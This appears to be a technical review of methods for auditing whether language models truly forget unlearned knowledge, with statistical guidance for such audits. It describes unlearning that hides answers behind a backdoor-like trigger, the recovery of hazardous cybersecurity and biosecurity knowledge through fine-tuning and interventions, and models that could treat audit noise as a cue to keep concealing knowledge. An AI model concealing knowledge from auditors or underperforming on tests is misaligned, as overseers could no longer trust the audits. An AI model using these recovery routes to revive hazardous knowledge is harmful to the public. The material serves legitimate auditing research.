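A single average direction describes the effect of unlearning only coarsely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic study published on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron.

A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes one number from the hidden state, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output vector $w_i$, the whole feed-forward part adds

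$$\sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i.$$

Unlearning can change when a neuron activates, how strongly it activates, or what it writes.

Researchers had largely given up on explaining models in terms of neurons, partly because a single neuron often activates on unrelated texts. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) argues that a neuron is easier to understand when researchers also look at its output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both contexts it pushes the model towards the token "John". In Shone and Dunlap's sample, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

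An auditor therefore does not need to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder to describe many of the neurons that unlearning altered. The comparison still requires the base model, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

### Scoring the answer instead of the letter

Shone and Dunlap applied the method to published models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that they used 23 models and 1,987 questions.

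The usual test shows the model four lettered options and counts the letter with the highest probability as its answer. On this test, some of the models scored close to 25 percent, about what random guessing would score. Another test leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Scored this way, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

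The two scores can differ because picking a letter takes extra steps: reading the options, choosing one and matching it to its letter. Unlearning could disrupt any of these steps while leaving the association between question and answer intact. An auditor who can only prompt the model might not notice this weakness in the test, but anyone who can see token probabilities can fix it without using the activations.

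A model could meet the "most of the questions" standard after losing all the relevant knowledge, because some of the original model's right answers will have been lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scored 45 percent by knowing about 27 percent of the answers and guessing among four options for the rest. About 41 percent of its right answers would then be guesses. Now suppose that unlearning removed all the knowledge, but the model repeated those lucky guesses because the wording of the options still favoured them. If it guessed afresh on the questions it used to know, it would still rank the right answer first on about 56 percent of the questions the original model got right. This is an extreme case, and it can't explain a model that keeps nearly all of its right answers. But a result just above half is weak evidence, and stronger evidence has to come from intervening in the models.

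### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap found two main mechanisms. In one, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the model's internal computation, much like the one RMU's random vector causes. They compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that training attaches to a particular trigger. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

The mechanism explains how unlearning can generalise to questions outside its training data, since any text that the model recognises as cybersecurity can set off the disruption. But a question that the model doesn't recognise as being about cybersecurity might not activate the trigger. This could be why irrelevant Hindi text recovered so many answers from the ELM model that Jang and colleagues tested, although nobody has traced that result to particular neurons.

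The other mechanism suppresses the answer near the output. The article reports it for gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which is designed to resist later fine-tuning. In these models, the answer seems to form partway through the layers and then weaken shortly before the end. Neurons that are normally active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times as active, and several hundred times as active in TAR.

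This could be enough. For example, if a neuron normally lowers the right token's logit by 0.1 relative to the alternatives, then at 50 times the activation it lowers the logit by 5, which divides the token's odds against those alternatives by about 148. Strong activations could also act indirectly by making the hidden state longer, so that the rescaling before the next layer shrinks everything the earlier layers added to it.

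The two mechanisms call for different audits. If the model suppresses an answer only in its last layers, an auditor may be able to read the answer from the middle layers with the logit lens. If the disruption starts earlier, the logit lens may not reveal the answer in those layers until the auditor removes the disruption. An auditor who used only the logit lens could therefore pass a model that still has the knowledge.

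### Undoing each mechanism

Shone and Dunlap found that two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the models' internal signals on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing that direction alone raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

These models all started below half, so scoring the answer text would presumably have placed them among the nine that seemed to have forgotten most of the material. The count of 14 models out of 23 that kept the knowledge is therefore too low. An internal intervention revealed knowledge that prompting and a better way of scoring the output had missed, and the gain is large enough to be hard to attribute to guessing.

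In several models, Shone and Dunlap also restored a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, so they restored roughly one in 10,000. The total matches an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, which has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers.

Restoring neurons raises the donor problem again, because the restored values come from a model that still had the knowledge. Restoring only a few neurons doesn't by itself rule this problem out, because 50 neurons in a model of this size have about 600,000 weights, which is ample room for a few facts.

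The companion study's attempts to remove facts provide better evidence. 新智元 reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, the experimenters had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the answer. If facts about cybersecurity are spread as widely, a few dozen neurons could hardly contain the answers to many separate questions. Those neurons had more likely been blocking answers held elsewhere. Experimenters could test this by restoring an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, or by checking whether one fixed set of neurons also brings back answers that they had not used to select it.

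The attempts to remove facts also suggest what real forgetting looks like. After the experimenters intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American author, instead of García Márquez. It didn't refuse to answer or become incoherent. A retain model might make the same kind of mistake, because it would have the remaining clues but no memory of the answer.

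The "John" neuron shows why removal on a larger scale is hard. Deleting it to weaken a model's knowledge of a password cracker would also affect an answer about the Bible. When training has to preserve general knowledge, suppressing a topic may be easier than separating all the neurons it shares with other topics, which could be why so many of these methods hide knowledge rather than remove it.

### Finding hidden behaviour with and without neurons

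Shone and Dunlap also measured how much internal access helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They used 68 adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Ten were clean, and the other 58 produced hidden behaviours such as believing a false fact or keeping a secret word. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, audited each of those 58 adapters three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

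| What the auditor could use | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and descriptions of neurons | 75% |

Across 68 adapters, the auditor with neuron descriptions did better on 31 and worse on one, according to 新智元. One model would discuss Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit's prompts never mentioned 2027, so the model's outputs showed no sign of this behaviour, but the auditor with neuron descriptions identified it in all three attempts.

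This is some of the clearest evidence that internal access can add to an audit, but it covers only one kind of prompt-only audit. In tests on other models that kept secrets, Cywiński and colleagues got far better results from prefilled answers than from most internal tools. The adapters had also learned a behaviour that leaves a trace in the weights, whereas in an unlearning audit the auditor looks for knowledge the model had before unlearning. Claude Opus 5.5 both produced and judged the findings, although it had the training descriptions to judge them against.

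### Recovery by changing the weights

All these interventions either leave the unlearned model's weights unchanged or restore a few neurons. Someone who has downloaded a model can instead train it further, without needing to know which mechanism hides the answers.

The researcher who tested refusal directions also fine-tuned the six Llama models on school mathematics problems. The problems contain no biosecurity material, so this training could not have taught the models the forgotten facts. The original model scored 73.2 percent on the biosecurity questions before unlearning.

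| Unlearning method | Biosecurity before | Biosecurity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| "I don't know" training | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

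In the earlier experiments, removing one direction recovered 57 percent of the accuracy that the RMU model had lost, whereas training the model on mathematics recovered 92 percent. Most of what removing the direction failed to recover was therefore still in the weights. An auditor who used one internal intervention to measure the surviving knowledge would have underestimated it badly.

After gradient difference, the model was guessing on general-knowledge questions as well as biosecurity ones, and further training improved both scores. Part of the biosecurity gain may therefore come from a general recovery that helped the model eliminate wrong options. The model unlearned using NPO with ILU still wrote incoherent text after further training, so its higher score probably reflects a change in which option it tends to choose. The model trained to say "I don't know" recovered little with either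 method, perhaps because more of its knowledge was gone, or only because neither method suited the way it withheld answers.

Doshi and Stickland found the same weakness in 2024, when ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored unlearned knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites their work and attributes the problem to unlearning's changes to weights that general abilities also use. As an alternative, it proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate parts of a model, called experts, which a developer can then remove.

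Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran a stricter test in 2024. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about other forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元. The models could not have learned these answers during fine-tuning, so the recovery must have had another source.

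### Defining robustness to recovery

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a definition that covers recovery through weights, activations or any other internal access. Let $L(f)$ be a model's average error on the forget set, from 0 for perfect answers to 1 for entirely wrong ones. An audit starts with the unlearned model $f_u$, knowledge of the unlearning method, the retain set and the forget-set questions without their answers. It produces a recovered model $f_r$. The unlearned model is α-effective and β-robust if

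$$L(f_u) \ge \alpha \quad\text{and some audit achieves}\quad L(f_r) \le \beta.$$

A high α means that the model seems to have forgotten, but a low β means that an audit can recover a lot, so the model is less robust. The difference α − β measures how much the audit recovered. β comes from the best audit tried so far, so a better one can only lower it.

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues changed how the model's output probabilities become text and left its weights unchanged. They trained DeepSeek-7B on invented personal details for 400 people, unlearned some of them, and then gave the model each answer up to the missing detail. For a postcode, they allowed only letters or digits where the format required them. Then, for most methods, they picked the *least* likely allowed character at each step.

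Picking the least likely characters can recover unlearned information because gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the right character, with no natural stopping point. A model that had never seen the postcode would not consistently rank the right character last. After gradient ascent with a KL term, the unlearned model gave nonsense when asked for postcodes, with an error of 100 percent. Picking its least likely characters recovered about 97 percent of the information, while doing the same with a retrained model left its postcode error unchanged. The 97 percent figure is imprecise because the postcode test covered only five people, with four wordings of each question.

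Refusal training doesn't make the answer less likely, so for models trained this way Hu and colleagues picked the most likely permitted character. This cut the error on years of birth from 0.82 to 0.03, and on blood types from 0.85 to 0.10. The same approach recovered little more after NPO, though a wider search still came closer to the right postcodes than random guessing.

The procedure suits postcodes and birth years because an auditor knows which characters to allow. Picking the least likely of 128,000 tokens would produce gibberish for an open question. The procedure needs only the output probabilities, so an auditor should try it on short, structured secrets before intervening on the activations.

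The definition doesn't include a comparison with a retain model. An audit that turned systematically wrong answers into random guesses would lower the error and give a positive α − β, even if the unlearned model could no longer reliably give any right answers. Hu and colleagues' retrained model provides that comparison.

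## Controls, sample sizes and false results

If an intervention raises an unlearned model's score, it has not necessarily recovered any knowledge. The model may have guessed, the intervention may have supplied the answer, or any other disturbance might have worked as well. Each of these errors has its own check:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat the intervention on a retain model | Lucky guesses, and answers that the intervention supplied |
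| Use a random vector of equal length | An effect that any disturbance would have |
| Ask about retained facts | General damage, or the repair of earlier damage |
| Choose the layer and strength on separate questions | Reporting the luckiest setting |
| Repeat the noise with new random draws | Reporting the luckiest draw |

### What each check involves

As in prompt tests, the retain model is the control, and only the unlearned model's gain beyond the retain model's is evidence of residual knowledge. *UNO* (2025) applied this rule to image-generating models by giving unlearned models and a retrained one the same brief training on 20 examples of the forgotten category. On a set of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained model did. However, each figure comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

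The comparison also depends on how the auditor words the questions. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) looked at unlearned models that matched a retrained model on the wordings used during unlearning. On new wordings of the same facts, their loss (the negative log-probability of the answer) was on average 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which corresponds to the answer being about 17 times as probable. An auditor who reuses the wordings from unlearning could therefore pass a model that still has the knowledge.

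A random vector of equal length is the usual test of whether the direction of an intervention matters, but it is a weak one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. For a small step of size $c$ along a direction $v$, the change in the model's predictions is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^\top F v,$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every vector until all of them changed the predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

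Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with whatever the user says. It raised the model's score by 4.23. None of 320 random vectors came close, and 95 percent of them scored below 2.35. But random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the original, so this shows only that unrelated directions do worse. They then built 320 vectors from the same pairs of examples as the original, randomly swapping the two members of each pair. Four of these beat the original, so it failed the strict threshold they had set in advance. All four had cosine similarities above 0.80 with the original, which makes them poor evidence that a different direction would have worked. An auditor who uses this control should report how closely the shuffled vectors resemble the real one.

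A good vector can pass all of these comparisons. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) fixed 109 settings in advance and found an average gain of 0.124 on new questions. The average gain was close to zero for each of the three kinds of comparison vector: those of equal length, those from shuffled labels and those with equal side effects.

Testing a model on facts it was meant to retain shows whether an intervention has changed its performance in general. A general decline is easy to interpret, but a general improvement can be mistaken for recovery of unlearned knowledge. For example, training the gradient difference model on mathematics problems improved its biosecurity score, but its general knowledge improved too, so part of the apparent recovery may have been repair of earlier damage.

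The retained questions should include some close to the forgotten topic. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) used RMU to unlearn WMDP's hazardous material from Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose about 10,000-fold on that material, about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields, and not at all on Wikipedia text. An auditor who tested only general knowledge would have missed the damage to harmless knowledge in the same fields.

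Repeated draws matter whenever the intervention has a random part. Suppose a model gives 6 right answers without noise, and 18, 11, 9, 12 and 10 with five different draws of noise. The average gain is 6 answers, but an auditor who reported only the first draw would claim a gain of 12. Random vectors used as controls also need repeated draws. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, with fixed seeds so that others could reproduce them. In one answer format, the steering effect measured against each of the five ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06, so it evidently didn't depend on the draw, which a single vector couldn't have shown.

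### A worked example with 40 questions

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor asks an unlearned model and a retain model 40 forget questions, with and without the intervention, and marks each answer right or wrong.

| Model | Right without | Right with | Newly right | Newly wrong | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 6 | 18 | 14 | 2 | 30 points |
| Retain | 5 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 10 points |

The estimate of residual knowledge is the difference between the two gains:

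$$\frac{18-6}{40} - \frac{9-5}{40} = 0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20.$$

To find its uncertainty, the auditor works question by question. Let $d_i$ be the change in the unlearned model's mark on question $i$ minus the change in the retain model's mark. Both models became right on the same three questions, which therefore count as zero. Suppose that overall $d_i$ is $+1$ on 13 questions, $-1$ on 5 and $0$ on 22. The average is 8/40, or 0.20, as before. The standard deviation is 0.648, so the standard error is

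$$\frac{0.648}{\sqrt{40}} = 0.103,$$

and the 95 percent confidence interval is $0.20 \pm 2.02 \times 0.103$, or from −0.01 to 0.41.

The audit is therefore compatible with both no residual knowledge and a great deal of it. Without the retain model, the auditor would have reported a gain of 30 points with an interval from 12 to 48, which looks conclusive. The same rates would give a margin of about 35 points either way with 16 questions, the size of ActPert's smallest TOFU test, and about 6 points with all 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set.

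Even these intervals may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. The usual formula also fails when a model gets every question wrong, because it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends for a single score, runs from 0 to 8.8 percent when a model gets 0 out of 40 questions right.

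*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a method by Bonett and Price for before-and-after comparisons with fewer than 100 questions. The method adds two imaginary questions, one that changed in each direction, before calculating the interval. It also fits this example, because every $d_i$ is −1, 0 or 1, and it gives an interval of −0.01 to 0.39. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed results, because they were too narrow in nearly all the simulations.

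These calculations treat the questions as independent, but 40 TOFU questions cover only two authors. If a model retains information about one author, it will probably do better on all 20 of that author's questions. Even a correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same author would mean that 40 questions provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones, and would widen the margin from 21 points to about 35. Forty questions about 40 different authors would be a better test.

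When another model marks the answers, its errors add to the uncertainty. Arawjo found that statistical tests on a judge model's raw scores can produce many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. Comparing differences cancels any bias that is the same in all four conditions, but not a bias towards longer answers if the intervention lengthens only the unlearned model's replies. Arawjo proposes having people mark a random sample, then using those marks to estimate the judge's bias and correct the results. The software requires at least 15 human marks, more than the ten replies that a researcher checked in the Microsoft study.

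### Choosing the best of 50 settings

Now suppose that the auditor tried 10 layers and 5 strengths and reported the best of the 50 results. If the intervention had no real effect and the results were independent, the best would lie about 2.25 standard errors above zero on average. With a standard error of 0.103, that is 23 points, more than the 20 points in the example. The chance that at least one interval would lie entirely above zero is

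$$1 - 0.975^{50} \approx 0.72.$$

Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller. If the 50 settings behaved like 10 independent tests, the best result would average 16 points, and the chance of a false positive would be 22 percent.

Neuroscientists know this problem from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Some of the many combinations of layer and activation pattern correlated with whether a film review was positive, although the model had learned nothing.

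The auditor can correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by 50, so a result would have to reach about 34 points to count as significant. Arawjo considers this too strict when results are strongly correlated and recommends methods that account for the correlation, such as Romano and Wolf's for tests with at least 30 questions.

Choosing the setting on separate questions avoids the problem but leaves fewer for the final test. Splitting the 40 in half would leave 20, which gives a margin of about 30 points. With 400 questions, the auditor could use 100 to choose the setting and 300 to test it, for a margin of about 7 points.

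### Models that recognise added noise

Noise audits usually rely on the assumption that a model does not react to noise as a signal. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to check this assumption in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. In each test they disturbed the activations for one sentence with either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero.

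When a prompt asked which of its two sentences had been disturbed, every model reached about 80 percent accuracy or more when the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. When the prompt had only one sentence, the models had to say whether it had been disturbed. They wrongly said yes for at most 12.6 percent of undisturbed sentences. At the highest strengths tested, most models correctly said yes at least 95.9 percent of the time for noise and at least 66 percent for dropout.

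Telling noise from dropout was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B identified both more accurately as the disturbance grew stronger, although most of the other models improved after seeing labelled examples.

Fornasiere and colleagues also checked whether the disturbance simply biased the models towards choosing the affected sentence or answering yes. At the same strengths, the models still answered at least 95 percent of simple questions about the sentences' content correctly. They rarely said yes to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French. For most models, the disturbance did not make sentences less probable, so these models were not just picking out odd-looking text. How the models recognise the disturbance remains unknown.

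Noise audits look for noise strengths at which the model can still answer, and the models recognised the noise at those strengths. A model that conceals knowledge could in principle use the noise as a cue to keep concealing it, and the audit would then miss knowledge that the model had not forgotten. The experiment does not show that any model does this, because the models reported the disturbance only when asked about it. Ordinary unlearning does not reward a model for reacting to noise, so the risk seems greater for models that have learned to underperform on tests. Giving the retain model the same noise controls for any reaction that the two models share, but not for one specific to the unlearned model. An auditor can look for such a reaction by checking whether noise changes how often the unlearned model refuses harmless questions.

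### Why decodable information may go unused

A simple case shows how a probe or decoder can read information that the model itself never uses. Suppose that a direction $v$ in the final hidden state adds the same amount $\lambda$ to every token's logit. If the state is $h_0 + s\,v$, where the number $s$ encodes a forgotten answer, and $W$ is the unembedding, the logits are

$$W(h_0 + s\,v) = W h_0 + s\lambda\,\mathbf{1}.$$

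Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so $s$ does not affect the output. A decoder that measures the state along $v$ can still recover $s$ exactly.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. If the effect of $v$ on the logits differs from a constant by at most $\varepsilon$, the information about the answer in the output is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the signal along $v$. The hidden state can still contain any amount of information about the answer. The proof shows that a model could hide an answer this way, but it doesn't show that unlearned models do.

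To find out whether a model uses the information a decoder finds, an auditor has to remove that information and see whether the answer changes. The answer may stay the same even if the model does use it, because later layers may compensate. Decoders can even succeed on a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe predicted the tone of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a model with random weights, since even random layers pass on information about the words in the text.

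Information that a model stores but does not use can still matter. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also train a decoder to recover it, and a law that requires erasure may apply whether or not the model uses the information.

### Decoders trained on hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of an unlearned model. Each decoder began as a copy of the model's unembedding and learned to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. The researchers trained each decoder on 80 percent of the forget set's questions and tested it on the other 20 percent. These decoders generate free text, unlike the multiple-choice probes in the original WMDP study.

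On TOFU, the decoders recovered more from the hidden states than appeared in the models' output for almost every method. The results were similar on MUSE, a benchmark that includes unlearning BBC news articles. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders at layer 28 all gave the correct year, 2005. On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, yet it leaked considerably more than the others when a decoder wrote out the answers.

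A decoder can also learn the answers itself. The TOFU model has about 1 billion weights, and the unembedding alone has about 260 million, more than enough to memorise 320 training answers. Testing on other questions rules out plain memorisation, but the decoder can still learn facts about the authors, because a random split leaves about 16 of each author's 20 questions in the training set. If several of those answers mention that an author writes historical fiction, the decoder can give that genre in answer to a test question, even if the unlearned model no longer contains that fact.

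Holding out whole authors would prevent this, because the training answers would reveal none of the facts in the test. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows why the precaution matters. An unlearned model fine-tuned on part of the forget set recovered little beyond the facts in that part, so testing it only on those facts would have made new learning look like recovered memory.

Training the same decoders on a retain model's hidden states would provide a further check, but Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report doing this. Their test sets are also small. Each MUSE task has 100 items, of which 20 are left for testing. If each item is marked right or wrong, the score has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

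The paper's new unlearning method, PARS, gives some evidence that what the decoders find matters in practice. It trains the model to make the decoders fail. After brief fine-tuning on part of the forget set, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reproducing the news articles word for word, compared with 41.3 for a rival designed to resist such fine-tuning. The paper describes this as a 61 percent reduction, but these figures give 35 percent. On TOFU, PARS did no better than plain NPO after fine-tuning; both scored 20.4.

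### Measuring residual knowledge in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, avoid training a decoder on the answers. They ask whether a hidden state reveals that a text belonged to the forget set. They train one simple classifier on the full model's final hidden states and another on the unlearned model's, and push the two to make the same predictions. With $Y$ for membership of the forget set, $B$ and $U$ for the two models' states and $H$ for uncertainty in bits, the residual knowledge is

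$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1,\,f_2}\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\bigr],$$

where the classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ must agree. The result measures how much information about membership both models share. These are the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU:

| Method | Residual knowledge (bits) | Unlearned knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 |
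| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Retrained model | 0.002 | – |

The retrained model's score is close to zero, so the classifiers were not just picking up differences in subject matter between the forget set and the other texts. The trained decoders were not checked against a retrained model in this way.

The figures are more useful for ranking methods than as exact amounts. In theory, residual and unlearned knowledge add up to the information in the full model, which does not depend on the unlearning method. But in the table they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU.

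Detecting membership is also different from recovering the answer. A model might detect that a question concerns a forgotten author, and decline to answer for that reason, without retaining any facts about the author's life. This may help explain why RMU does best on this measure even though the decoders recovered the most information from it on WMDP, although the two studies also used different benchmarks and layers.

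Even so, the measure helps predict in which models an attacker can restore the unlearned knowledge. Goel and colleagues attacked unlearned models by fine-tuning them on a few harmless examples and by removing a direction linked to refusal. Across three model families, residual knowledge correlated with attack success at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. A membership test based on output probabilities did worse in all six comparisons, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.51. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation unexplained, so the measure can't replace the attacks, but it can help an auditor decide which models to attack first.
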